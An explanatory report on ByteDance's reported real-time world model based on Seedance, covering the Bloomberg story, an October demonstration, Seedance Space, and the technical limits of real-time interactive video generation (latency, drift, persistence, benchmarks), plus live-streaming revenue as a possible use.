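# Live streams, games and short dramas as uses for ByteDance's real-time world model

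## What Bloomberg reported and what ByteDance has shown since

ByteDance, the Chinese internet company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, develops Seedance, a family of AI models that produce finished video clips from text, images and other references. On 7 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was preparing a model based on Seedance that would generate video while the user watches. People could use it to create interactive virtual worlds for live streams, games and short dramas, which are phone serials with episodes lasting one to a few minutes. ByteDance has not announced such a model. The public evidence consists of Bloomberg's story, one demonstration in October, and a related headset product, Seedance Space, which the company launched in December.

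### The report of 7 September

Bloomberg's report, syndicated in The Star as *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*, attributes most of its news to anonymous people familiar with the matter. More than one of them said that Zhang Yiming, who co-founded ByteDance in 2012, was overseeing the work himself, coordinating business units and directing AI resources and computing capacity to it. They said the model would build on Seedance and be used for live streams, games and short dramas. It could launch "as soon as next month", meaning October, though one of the people warned that the timing was uncertain and plans might change. A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to a request for comment.

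The performance figures come from a single person, who said the model can deliver video at 20 frames per second with a latency of about 0.05 seconds. Latency here should mean the delay between a user's action and the first frame that shows its effect. But at 20 frames per second each frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so the two figures may both be measuring how long the model takes to make one frame. Bloomberg also reported that the video would be generated in the cloud, to spare the headset the heavy computing. A user's command would then have to travel to a data centre and the picture back, and it is unclear whether the latency figure includes that trip.

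The choice of device is also odd. Bloomberg described worlds that respond to the voices or movements of people wearing a headset from Pico, ByteDance's virtual- and mixed-reality hardware unit, but live streams and short dramas reach most of their audience on phones. Bloomberg did not say whether or how phone users could steer such a world.

财联社's *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026), a short item from the financial paper STAR Market Daily, reported the plan in Chinese the next day. The paper credited its own reporter, but the item describes the same Seedance base and lists the same three uses in the same order, so it adds little as a second source. On 9 September, 李 (2026), a reporter at another financial paper, the National Business Daily, wrote in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* that ByteDance had given no official response and that some insiders called parts of the market talk untrue. 李 did not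 specify which parts. They could include the date, the speed figures, Zhang's role or rumours that Bloomberg never printed. The remark is a reason to treat the details with caution, but it does not refute any one of them.

October then passed without a release. The main events from June to December 2026, in order:

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | 36Kr describes a plan to release a world model by year's end | Unnamed sources |
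| 31 July | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 | Product |
| 24 August | Pico moves its headset launch from 2 September to the fourth quarter | Company statement |
| 7 September | Bloomberg describes the real-time model | Unnamed sources |
| 9 September | Some insiders dispute parts of the market talk | Unnamed sources |
| 11 October | A presenter shows a ByteDance world model on a Douyin Group programme | Demonstration |
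| 28 October | Google releases Genie 4, a rival system | Product preview |
| 1 December | Word of a Seedance 3.0 release in late December | Press report |
| 2 December | ByteDance launches Seedance Space with a new Pico headset | Product |
| 3 December | Word of a world-model launch in mid-December | Unattributed talk |

### World models and video generators

Bloomberg classed the project as a world model. In entertainment, the term means a system that predicts how an environment changes and shows the result of a user's actions as video. The technology site TNW defines it similarly in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming*, as a system that has learned how environments behave well enough to render one that responds coherently to the person in it.

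字母榜's *世界”等待张一鸣* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, uses the example of a man turning left to explain how a world model differs from a video generator. With a video generator, the user has to request a new clip in which the man turns left. With a world model, the user presses a key and sees him turn. The system must work out how the camera view, the man, the objects and the space around them should change, show the result immediately, and be ready for another key press.

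Seedance is currently a clip generator. According to *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch note from ByteDance's AI research division, ByteDance Seed, version 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and can extend the result over several rounds. The user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, and can edit the output at chosen timestamps. None of these controls work while the video is being watched.

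Closing that gap takes more than speed. 梦瑶 (2026), in *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了。。。*, an article from the Chinese AI outlet QbitAI, illustrates this with a cup. Current video models can fairly easily keep a cup looking the same throughout a clip. If a user is free to lift the cup, put it down or push it off the table, the system also has to track where the cup is and predict the collision or the fall. An interactive world has to stay plausible whatever the user does, not just along the one path a clip's maker chose.

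Building on a video generator is still a sensible way to start. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has called video generation a very effective route to world models, because existing footage provides plenty of training material without special collection. 李 quoted that view in the September article, which also included startup founder Wu Wei's complaint that people keep stretching the definition of a world model, as they did with the metaverse. Inside ByteDance, the label also covers work on robots, so an announcement of "a world model" would not by itself mean that the model in Bloomberg's story had arrived.

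### What 36Kr described in June

Three months before Bloomberg's story, the Chinese business news site 36Kr reported on the state of the research. *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* (Cheng, 2026) gives that account in English, again mostly from unnamed people close to the company. World models came first among the four priorities. Wu Yonghui, who leads ByteDance's Seed division, had set the division a target of releasing a world model by the end of 2026, with its performance to be judged against Genie 3, Google's system for generating worlds that a user can explore.

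ByteDance had come to the field late. Zhou Chang began leading world-model research there in 2024, after joining from Alibaba, but the view inside the company was that the technical routes and commercial uses were both unclear and that a lead in video generation was more urgent. In 2025 a small research effort began on vision-language-action models, which combine seeing, understanding language and planning actions, and are used mainly in robotics. Seed did not set up a group to pursue 3D simulation for entertainment and games until after the Lunar New Year of 2026, when it put Fan Haoqi, a former researcher at Meta's FAIR laboratory, in charge.

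No source confirms which team is building the model in Bloomberg's story. TNW assigned it to this 3D simulation route, which is a reasonable guess because the intended uses match. But Cheng also describes a separate effort inside the Seedance team, called "dynamic generation", in which users type instructions to change a video's content and plot in real time. This fits at least as well, since Bloomberg's model builds on Seedance and has short dramas among its uses. The model could also be a merger of the two projects, as Bloomberg mentioned that Zhang was coordinating units across the company.

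A 3D simulation can store a room as geometry, so the table is still there when the user turns round. A system that only predicts the next picture needs some other way to keep track of the table. Bloomberg's phrase "real-time spatial video generation" could describe either design.

Wu repeatedly told internal meetings that results in world models and robotics fell short of expectations, according to one of 36Kr's sources. Another source put ByteDance about 10% behind the world's best systems in internal tests from early 2026. That figure is hard to interpret without the name of the test, because a 10% gap in picture quality would be a very different problem from a 10% gap in how long a world stays consistent. World models had the largest training-data budget of any model type at the company, an eight-figure sum in yuan, or about $1.5 million to $15 million at the exchange rate in Cheng's article.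 One data supplier estimated that this was three to four times what other companies spend.

An earlier commentary, 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026), suggested that these complaints may explain why Zhang stepped in, but it gave no source for the link. It also described a staff meeting at Seed in late July where Zhang called Seedance distinctive in the market and encouraged the division to build models with their own character instead of following the leaders' routes. A world model built on the company's most successful generator would fit that advice.

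Guo Tao, an investor outside the company, said ByteDance has the video data, the engineering skill and the experience of running computing at scale, but lacks data on physical interaction and has little experience in 3D simulation. He also doubted that its flat short videos would transfer directly to three-dimensional spaces, and he expected world models in general to take three to five years to become usable on a large scale.

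### The demonstration in October

The public first saw something of this work on 11 October 2026, in the technology segment of a Douyin Group programme, 2026 美好奇妙夜 (roughly, "Wonderful Night"). The presenter was Tim, of the Chinese video channel 影视飓风. 梦瑶 described the sequence the next day:

1. From a single typed sentence, the system generated a room from the viewpoint of a miniature person.
2. With a keyboard and mouse, the user climbed onto a paper plane and flew it freely around the room.
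3. The user asked for a spoon. One appeared in the scene, and the miniature figure climbed it like a rock face.
4. The user drew a door. Behind it lay outer space, and the figure passed straight from one setting into the other.

Each step of the sequence requires something that an ordinary clip generator does not offer. During the flight, the picture has to follow the controls. To make a spoon appear on request, the model has to change the scene mid-session, and the figure then has to interact with the spoon to climb it. The door connects two previously unconnected places. Of the three planned uses, the sequence is closest to a game, and nothing in it resembled a live stream with an audience or a drama with a plot.

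The accounts differ on whether the broadcast included an on-stage demonstration, as 梦瑶 wrote, or a video shown by Tim, as 字母榜 wrote. This partly determines how much the broadcast proves, because an editor can cut waiting time, failed attempts and objects that changed shape while off camera from a video. Even in a live performance, the team could have rehearsed the prompts and chosen a path through the room that they knew would work. The broadcast is therefore fair evidence that ByteDance has software that can make scenes of this kind and let someone move through them, but it doesn't show much about how well the software works for a stranger with an unexpected request.

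Neither account gives the frame rate, the delay between a key press and the resulting picture, the length of an unbroken session, or the computing power used. The accounts also don't describe the figure going back through the door to see whether the room, the plane and the spoon were still in place. That would have tested persistence, a world's ability to keep places, objects and past events as they were while the user looks elsewhere.

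The method is also uncertain. ByteDance has another model, Seed3D, that turns one image into a textured 3D object ready for use in simulation software. The spoon could have been an object of that sort inside a fairly conventional 3D engine, or the world model could have drawn every frame directly as video. The footage alone is not enough to tell which method was used. The controls also differ from Bloomberg's account. Tim's demonstration used a keyboard and mouse, while the model Bloomberg described was meant to follow the voice or movements of someone in a headset, though one model could accept all of these inputs. ByteDance has not confirmed that the two systems are the same, and 字母榜 noted at the end of October that ByteDance had published no specific information about its world model.

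### Whether Seedance Space is the reported model

On 2 December ByteDance launched Seedance Space in Beijing with a new headset, the Pico Space Pro. Lignel (2026), in *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*, describes Seedance Space as a model that builds on Seedance 2.5 and produces 180-degree video, with a separate image for each eye so that the viewer perceives depth. A consumer app turns a single sentence into such a scene.

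Seedance Space could easily be mistaken for the model in Bloomberg's story. Both use Seedance and a Pico headset, and headset makers often use "spatial video" to mean only stereoscopic footage. ByteDance's official slogan for the feature, reported in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026), adds to the confusion because it translates roughly as "generate it on the spot, lift your foot and walk in".

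The published features point the other way:

| Feature | Reported model | October demonstration | Seedance Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Seedance, version unknown | Not disclosed | Seedance 2.5 |
| Output | Interactive virtual worlds | A scene to move through and edit | 180-degree stereoscopic video |
| Control during viewing | Voice or movement | Keyboard and mouse, new objects on request | None announced |
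| Frame rate | About 20 per second | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Latency | About 0.05 seconds | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Place of generation | Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Device | Pico headset | Computer | Pico Space Pro |
| Status on 5 December | Unreleased | Public showing only | Available in China |

Control is the most important row in the table. Someone watching 180-degree video can turn their head to see another part of the picture, but in ordinary footage of this type the viewpoint stays where the camera was. Despite the slogan, stepping forward does not bring the viewer closer to anything, and the people in the scene do not react. ByteDance has announced no feature that would change this for Seedance Space. Blanks elsewhere in the table make the comparison less certain, particularly on where the generation happens. PICO moved the Space Pro's computing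 and battery off the wearer's head into a tethered unit, and Lignel notes that ByteDance has not revealed whether generation runs on the headset, on that unit or on company servers.

The launch coverage does not link Seedance Space to the world model either. *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (李, 2026) repeated ByteDance's description of Seedance Space as the world's first "immersive video generation model" and did not mention worlds that respond to a user. A day later, ITBear's *字节PICO发布Space Pro 双芯架构与沉浸内容成看点* listed Seedance 2.5, Seedance Space and "the world model" as separate ByteDance products for generating space, with the world model still to come.

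Seedance Space is therefore most likely a different product, perhaps one that came out of the same push. Pico's delay gives this guess some support. When the company postponed its headset on 24 August, two weeks before Bloomberg's story, it said it had found "an exciting new opportunity" in final testing and wanted time for a major software upgrade. Generated immersive video would fit that description, but so would an interactive world that was not ready by December. Bloomberg's sources may also have confused two projects, one with the reported speed and another planned for the headset.

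ByteDance's next occasion for an announcement is Volcano Engine's FORCE conference in mid-December. ITBear reported an unattributed rumour that ByteDance would release a world model there that generates interactive 3D scenes in real time from a user's input and simulates physical movement and changes in the environment. That description is much closer to Bloomberg's than any product on sale is. The same item mentioned 180-degree 3D video generation as a separate part of the programme, so the source of the rumour also treated the two as distinct. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) points to a new generation of Seedance within weeks, so the base may soon change too. As of 5 December, none of this had happened.

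### ByteDance's platforms for the three uses

ByteDance has not explained how a real-time model would reach users. 字母榜 sketched a division of labour in which Seed generates the worlds, Volcano Engine supplies the computing, the creative tools make them easier to build, Douyin and the short-drama business distribute them, and Pico provides the way in. That is a commentator's outline, though the businesses in it are real. The ones that matter for the three formats are these:

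- **Douyin** is the short-video and live-streaming app in China, and the obvious home there for a live stream that uses generated worlds.
- **TikTok** is its counterpart abroad. In the United States ByteDance no longer has control: in January 2026 the American business passed to a joint venture in which Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX are the leading investors and ByteDance holds just under 20%.
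- **Hongguo** is ByteDance's short-drama app in China.
- **Pico** makes the headsets and runs a store with more than 900 games and other apps, by ITBear's count.
- **Jianying**, a video editor with the name CapCut abroad, and **Jimeng**, a tool for generating images and video, are where creators already work.
- **Volcano Engine** rents out computing and sells access to ByteDance's models, so it could carry a real-time model to game studios and drama producers outside the company.

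## How a video model can respond to a user in real time

Seedance delivers finished clips, but the model in Bloomberg's story would have to generate video while someone watches and steers. Developers now have a fairly standard way to turn a clip generator into a live one. ByteDance researchers did this in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), converting an 8-billion-parameter clip generator into one that produces 24 frames per second as the viewer watches. Generating video fast enough is therefore the easier part. A live model must also react promptly, follow the user's instructions and keep its world consistent, and current systems are much weaker at these tasks. In *StreamEval* (2026), a benchmark of live video models, the world generator that was best at following instructions carried out only about a quarter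 of them.

### Why an ordinary generator cannot respond

Most video generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers mix real video with random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the mixing. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, a survey of efficient video generation, give a common recipe for the mixture:

xₜ = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

Here x₁ is the real video, z₀ is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network learns to predict x₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the video. To make a new clip, the generator starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction, often about 50, and each step requires running the entire network. Training and generation both use a compressed version of the video, called latents, which a decoder turns into ordinary frames at the end.

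Generation time is one obstacle. *Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 50 minutes for a five-second clip from Wan2.1, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Using newer chips, or more of them, shortens the wait. But even a very fast clip generator could not respond to a user during the clip, because it refines all the frames together. Each frame draws on every other frame, including later ones, so the first frame is not finished until the last one is. When a viewer presses a key three seconds in, the rest of the clip has already been generated and the key press cannot change it.

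### Making the frames in order

A live system cuts the video into short chunks and makes them one after another. For each chunk, the network receives the earlier chunks and the user's latest action, and nothing from the future. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. Language models produce text the same way, one word or part of a word at a time. In the notation of probability, the model of a whole video becomes a product of small predictions:

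p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, a₂) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a₃) · …

Each x is now a chunk, and each a is the action that applies to it. The system can show x₁ while it generates x₂, and the user can still change a₃.

Developers disagree about how generating video in order affects picture quality. Team Visko (2026) argue in *Visko Orbis 1.0* that it should help with physics. A ball's motion depends on its state a moment earlier, so a model that works forwards can compute a bounce from finished frames of the approach, while a model that refines the whole clip at once must compute it while the approach is still noisy. Their system led three tests of physical plausibility, but this is only weak support because it differs from its competitors in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues note that many methods of converting a model to work forwards prevent each frame from drawing on later ones, and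 that a network originally trained without that restriction may lose quality. Their own model, Helios, also works chunk by chunk, but it keeps two-way attention within each chunk and takes the earlier video as clean input.

Working in order doesn't reduce the 50 steps. To do that, developers use distillation, in which they train a second network, the student, to reach in one or a few large steps what the original reaches in many small ones. The student can learn to imitate the original's result after several steps or, in consistency distillation, to produce the same finished picture from any point along the original's path. With very few steps, direct imitation tends to lose sharpness, so many recent systems add adversarial training. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated video from real video, and the student learns to produce video that the discriminator can't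 distinguish from real video. Yuan and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to three this way.

Each new chunk also has to draw on the earlier ones, and reprocessing them all would take up most of the network's time. The network therefore stores the intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. Because the cache would otherwise grow throughout the session, developers usually limit it to a recent window, which keeps the computation per frame constant. Lin and colleagues used a window of only five seconds, and Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) used two in *MIRA*, a model that generates four-player matches of the car-football game Rocket League. Some information from older frames survives because those frames influenced the ones still in the window, but the network can no longer look up the older frames themselves.

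To respond to controls, the network must be trained on video paired with a record of the user's actions. Hu and colleagues recorded 10,000 hours of matches between bots, with every key press aligned to the frame it affected. Their model turns the current key presses into a set of numbers that adjusts the signals in every layer of the network. Ordinary internet video has no record of key presses, but this may be only a modest gap for ByteDance, whose strength is short video. Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy (2026), in *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, added keyboard and mouse control to an open video model with only 64 hours of selected footage, partly by reusing components from an earlier system that had about 1,200 hours of labelled play. The added controls mostly handle movement, and they list reliable physical interaction with objects among the things their system lacks. The 64-hour figure therefore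 doesn't show how much data a model would need to let a user lift a cup.

The last change is a small queue between the generator and the player's browser. Hu and colleagues generate two frames at a time, and a player would notice if they arrived in bursts, so the queue releases them at an even pace. If the queue fills up, the generator pauses, because frames made too far ahead would reflect old key presses.

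### ByteDance's generator of 2025 and what 2026 added

Lin and colleagues at ByteDance Seed combined these changes in a model that makes four video frames in a single run of the network. It produced 736×416 video at 24 frames per second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 1280×720 video on eight, in both cases for up to a minute. To convert the clip generator, the team first retrained it to predict the next frame from real earlier frames, then used consistency distillation to cut the number of steps, and finally trained it against a discriminator.

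The conversion barely changed quality on five-second clips. The live model scored 89.5 for motion and consistency over time and 66.6 for the quality of single frames, compared with 90.4 and 66.1 for the unconverted model. The team also built two interactive versions, one that animates a virtual human from a sequence of poses and one that lets the user move a camera through a scene. Neither lets the user pick up or change anything in the picture.

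No source connects this paper with the model in Bloomberg's story, but the paper shows that making a ByteDance video generator run in real time was feasible fifteen months before that story.

Later systems have surpassed most of its figures. Helios, a 14-billion-parameter model whose two lead authors did the work as interns at ByteDance, reaches 19.5 frames per second on a single H100. *Vidu S1* (2026) describes digital characters that follow spoken instructions, in 540p video at up to 42 frames per second on consumer graphics cards. Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy's preview system runs at 14 to 15 frames per second at 480p on an RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs. Team Visko generate 832×480 video on several GPUs and enlarge it to 4K in real time, at 24 frames per second. Bloomberg's claims of 20 frames per second and voice control are quite ordinary by comparison, but the latency figure stands out.

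### Why a high frame rate does not mean a quick response

The Rocket League model has 5 billion parameters and runs on one B200, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. One full step, from updating the world to decoding two frames, takes about 70 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, two frames play for 100 milliseconds, so the chip finishes each pair with about 30 milliseconds to spare.

Now suppose the system reads the controls at the start of each step, and steps start 100 milliseconds apart. If a player presses a key just before a step begins, the first frame showing the effect is ready 70 milliseconds later. If the player presses it just after a step begins, the system doesn't read it until the next step, so the response takes almost 170 milliseconds. The average is 120 milliseconds for presses at random moments. The network connection and the delivery queue add to all of these times. A version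 that made four frames per step in the same 70 milliseconds could double the frame rate without shortening the player's wait.

*ShowNow* (Song, Fang and Shou, 2026) measured how chunk length affects response time by comparing two versions of a 5-billion-parameter model, both running at about 16 frames per second on one H100. The version that made twelve frames at a time, or 750 milliseconds of video, took a median of 620 milliseconds from a key press to the first displayed frame that followed the command. The version that made four frames at a time took about 210 milliseconds. Some of that gain came from keeping fewer frames waiting for display, but with equally short queues the twelve-frame version still took 536 milliseconds.

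With its shorter chunks, the faster version matched the reference footage less closely than the slower one, and after a minute its output had drifted much further from that footage. It followed commands more accurately in the first half-second after a change (81% against 59%), but less accurately once the new command had been in effect for a while (90% against 97%).

While one chunk plays, ShowNow also generates a continuation for each of eight possible commands, then shows the one that matches the player's command. This barely changed the median delay, but it cut the share of missing frames when a player resumed after a pause from 1.56% to 0.09%. It also raised the share of time the chip was busy from 19% to 80%. This method depends on having a short list of commands. No system could prepare a response to every possible spoken request, such as the request for a spoon in ByteDance's October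 demonstration.

### Actions that arrive in the middle of a chunk

Most key presses arrive while the model is already generating a chunk. Usually, the model finishes that chunk with the old action and applies the new one to the next. Duan, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Swerve, Don't Wait* that switching to the new action for the chunk's remaining steps hardly works. The first step effectively fixes the movement, and the later ones mostly fill in detail. In six models, the last step responded to a change of action only 2% to 17% as strongly as the first step did, and whatever the first step took from the old action remained almost unchanged in the finished chunk.

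Their method, Swerve, goes back and repeats the first step with the new action. It keeps half of the detail that the model had already added, and it normally skips one later step to make up the time. The paper's formula for the resulting delay is

delay = (1 − r/K) · L + (n/K) · L + τ

where K is the number of steps per chunk, r is the number completed when the user acts, L is how long a chunk plays, n is the number of extra steps, and τ is the time from the start of the current chunk to the first frame that follows the new action. Take HY-WorldPlay, a world model from the Chinese company Tencent, whose results imply chunks of about 667 milliseconds. If the action arrives after two of four steps, half of the previous chunk still has to play, which takes 333 milliseconds. With Swerve, the response appears 83 milliseconds into the current chunk, for a total of about 417. Without it, the response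 waits for the following chunk, and the total is 1,125.

Those millisecond totals assume hardware that can finish each chunk while the previous one plays. The workstation chips in the test were too slow for this, and the measured response on them took 9.6 seconds with Swerve and 18 seconds without it, a reduction of almost half.

### What Bloomberg's 0.05 seconds may mean

The distance between the user and the server adds a delay that no change to the model can remove. *Video = World + Event Stream* (Wan Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes Wan-Streamer v0.3, which generates a talking, gesturing character that reacts to the user's speech and camera image. The model accounts for about 200 milliseconds of the delay, and the team allows another 350 for the trip to the server and back, for a total of about 550. This total is measured from the end of each 160-millisecond unit of user input, so the response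 to something the user does early in a unit can take longer.

Published latency figures cover very different stretches of the process:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 0.16 s | Matches the time to make one four-frame chunk |
| Hu and colleagues | About 0.07 s | One step, up to two decoded frames |
| Wan Team | About 0.2 s | From a complete unit of input to the decoded response |
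| Wan Team, with network | About 0.55 s | The same, plus an assumed round trip |
| Song and colleagues | 0.21 s (median) | From key press to display, without a network |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.42 s | From key press to display on sufficiently fast hardware, with Swerve |
| Team Visko | Under 1 s on average | From a new text prompt to a visible change |
| Bloomberg's source | About 0.05 s | Not stated |

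The 0.05-second figure most likely describes generation time alone, since one frame at 20 frames per second also lasts 0.05 seconds. This is an inference, but it has a precedent in ByteDance's earlier paper, where Lin and colleagues reported a latency of 0.16 seconds and a measured speed of 24.8 frames per second. Four frames at that speed take 0.16 seconds.

If that reading is right, and the model makes one frame per step and reads the controls at the start, a user would wait 50 to 100 milliseconds, not counting network delay. With the Wan Team's allowance for the network, the wait would be 400 to 450 milliseconds. TNW reported cloud rendering at roughly 50 milliseconds, which sounds like the entire delay, but it was summarising Bloomberg and had no separate source. A complete response in 50 milliseconds would need a nearby data centre and a model that made its frame in a fraction of that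 time, and nothing in the table is close to that fast. Duan and colleagues cite research on games in which a delay of a few hundred milliseconds already made control worse, so the difference matters for the planned uses.

### How errors build up

An autoregressive model continues from its own output. If the developers train it only on real footage, it doesn't learn to continue from slightly faulty frames. Each chunk adds small faults, the next chunk builds on them, and the picture becomes less and less realistic. Lin and colleagues trained one version with only real frames as its history, and its output began to break down after only a few frames. In their one-minute comparison, the output of two other streaming models and of their own unconverted generator deteriorated badly after 20 to 30 seconds.

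Their remedy, student forcing, makes training resemble actual use. The model receives one real frame and continues from its own frames after that, and the discriminator evaluates the result. Few long real shots are available for comparison, because the average shot in most training sets lasts only eight seconds. The team therefore had the model generate a full minute and the discriminator evaluate it in ten-second segments. Training on a minute instead of ten seconds raised the score for motion and consistency in one-minute videos from 85.9 to 89.8. It also meant that a visual defect, once it appeared, could stay in the scene for a long time, because the discriminator favoured consistency.

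Yuan and colleagues instead looked for separate causes. One is the numbering of frames. After a few seconds, the model reaches numbers that never occurred in its training, and it may even jump back to the opening scene. They therefore numbered frames relative to the current chunk. Colours also shift as a video gets longer, so they kept the first frame permanently in the model's history as a fixed reference. To counter accumulating blur and noise, they damaged the history frames during training so that the model learned to continue well from a poor picture.

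Such methods have made drift much less of a barrier than it was in 2025. In the Rocket League model, picture quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period the team measured, and some sessions ran for hours without collapsing. That game is a favourable case, with three arenas and the same kind of bot driving every car in the training data. Team Visko report hour-long videos across many subjects with no evident loss of quality or colour. Cheaper systems still drift. In one long session from Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy, the colours became too strong and the textures faded. The colours later partly recovered, but the fine texture did not.

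### What happens to things outside the picture

A video can stay sharp for an hour while the world in it changes for no reason. In a simple case from Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy, the user turns the camera away from a place, turns it back, and finds trees that were not there before. The model had no record of the place, so it generated a plausible new one. Lin and colleagues reported difficulty keeping people and scenes the same, and traced it partly to the short window of earlier frames and partly to a discriminator that judged only short segments.

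A longer window would help, but it would give the network more to process for every frame and so slow the response. Recent systems are designed to use past frames selectively. Helios compresses older frames more heavily than recent ones. HY-WorldPlay stores past frames and retrieves those whose camera position suits the current view. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) describes another system with a broadly similar memory, but still lists four goals as hard to achieve together: recall across views, keeping the identity of moving subjects, making changes requested by text, and real-time speed.

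Retrieving old frames also works better for scenery than for events. Suppose a user pushes a cup off a table, walks out of the room and comes back. An old frame shows the cup on the table, and a newer one may show only the floor where it landed. To show the room correctly, the system has to work out which frame is out of date. If a candle was burning in the meantime, no stored frame shows how far it should have burned down. Full persistence needs a record of what has happened and what should have continued, as well as how things looked.

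### How well current systems do what users ask

*StreamEval*, which appeared in October 2026, covers 38 models and 300 scripted sessions lasting from 15 seconds to five minutes. In its world-generation task, requests to change objects, actions, the camera or the layout arrive while the video is running. "Following" is the percentage of requests the model carried out, and "continuity" is the percentage of the session in which movement, objects and space stayed consistent. All scores run from 0 to 100.

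| System | Picture quality | Stability | Following | Continuity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFlow | 40.9 | 40.4 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| Krea Realtime | 35.6 | 42.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 31.6 |
| HY-World 1.5 WorldPlay | 50.6 | 48.1 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 31.4 |
| HappyOyster 1.0 Adventure | 58.3 | 56.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 30.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 6.7 | 34.5 | 29.9 |
| Helios | 28.8 | 28.0 | 14.4 | 19.9 | 22.8 |

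MemFlow has the highest overall score of the 17 systems in this task. HappyOyster has the best picture but the lowest scores for following requests and for continuity, so an attractive demonstration is poor evidence that a model will follow requests. AI models judged the results, and the scoring was harsh in some respects. A request counted as a failure if the requested result was missing from any frame that showed its target, and a system got zero for any operation it did not support, so a model designed only for walking around will fail many of these requests. The list leaves out Google's Genie, and none of the scores measures response time.

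Video models do much better at narrower tasks. Hu and colleagues tested whether a separate network could identify which of nine keys a player had pressed from the generated video. For a single-player test version, it did so about 91% as well as it did on faithful reconstructions of real matches. On the same benchmark where world generators score so low, the best talking avatar scored 89 out of 100 for live dialogue. The best system for altering an existing video as it played followed 72% of text instructions, but its picture quality scored only 23. A generated presenter is much closer to dependable use than an open-ended generated world.

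### Predicting frames or building a 3D scene

Game engines avoid the memory problem by storing the scene as geometry. A generator can also produce shapes and surfaces once, then let ordinary graphics software draw them from whatever angle the user chooses. Drawing a stored scene takes far less computing than generating every frame with a large neural network, and the view can change almost as soon as the user moves.

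Stored geometry, however, does not specify how things move. Hu and colleagues write that systems that generate explorable 3D scenes aim for visual and geometric consistency "without modeling scene dynamics". A generated kitchen may have a tap, but someone still has to add the water and the rules for how it flows. The same is true of the movement of a crowd, a face or a curtain in the wind. A frame generator learns such movement from ordinary video, without hand-written rules, and can show things that no designer prepared. But it can't guarantee that the kitchen will look the same a minute later, and the computing costs continue for as long as the user keeps watching.

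ByteDance has worked on both approaches. Its models include Seed3D, which generates 3D objects, and Depth Anything 3, which estimates depth and camera position from images. Geometry can also improve a frame generator without appearing in the final product. Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy used Depth Anything 3 to prepare training data for their frame generator, and HY-WorldPlay uses camera geometry to select which old frames to retrieve.

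A product could go further and store the room as geometry while a video model generated the people, the weather and the effects. Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy list a separate record of the scene among the options for their next version. Keeping the two parts consistent is difficult. If the video model shows a window breaking, the stored scene has to be updated too, or the window will be whole again when the user looks back.

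## Live streams steered by a host and an audience

Live streaming is a forgiving first use for a generated world because the host can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. If a broken window is intact when the camera returns to it, the host can laugh about it and carry on. The host can also remember what happened ten minutes ago and decide which request to take next, which current world models do badly. But much of the business depends on viewers' attachment to the host, and it is not obvious how much they would pay for a better background.

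### How Douyin and TikTok earn from live streams

Viewers buy a platform's virtual currency and spend it on gifts, which appear on screen as animations. The platform keeps a share and pays the rest to the host, often through an agency. In shopping streams, the host demonstrates products that viewers can buy without leaving the app, and the seller pays a commission. Sellers and hosts also buy advertising to attract more viewers.

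ByteDance is privately held and publishes no breakdown of this income, so the best figures cover whole industries. 邢 (2026), in *2025年我国网络表演行业整体营收超2213亿元*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that China's online-performance industry, which includes live streaming and short video on all platforms, had revenue of 221.36 billion yuan in 2025, up 4.1%. *《中国网络表演（直播与短视频）行业发展报告（2025—2026）》发布* (和, 2026), a summary of the same industry report, puts the number of accounts that go live in a month at about 37.6 million. Divided evenly among them, the revenue would be less than 6,000 yuan per account per year. Incomes are very uneven, but the average suggests that a typical host could spend little on computing.

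Group streaming has grown faster. Several performers sing or dance on a lit stage while viewers send gifts to their favourites. 和 values the market at more than 15 billion yuan. Douyin is now recruiting theatre companies to stream this way, and its new programme guarantees them up to 18,000 yuan a month. *抖音发起“大戏上团播”计划* (中华网, 2026) reports that 57 state companies had given more than 16,000 such streams by June, with 320 million viewer visits, or roughly 20,000 per stream. At the launch show, several cameras framed the dancers for upright phone screens. Producers of these streams already pay for sets, lighting and camera work, so they are more plausible early customers for a generated world than someone chatting from a bedroom.

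Live shopping is far larger by value. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Live-Stream Commerce Surpasses 6 Trillion Yuan* (2026) reports 660 million users and a 20% rise in transactions. The 6 trillion yuan is the price of the goods, not the platforms' income. One of the report's two publishers, Meione, is a live-shopping agency.

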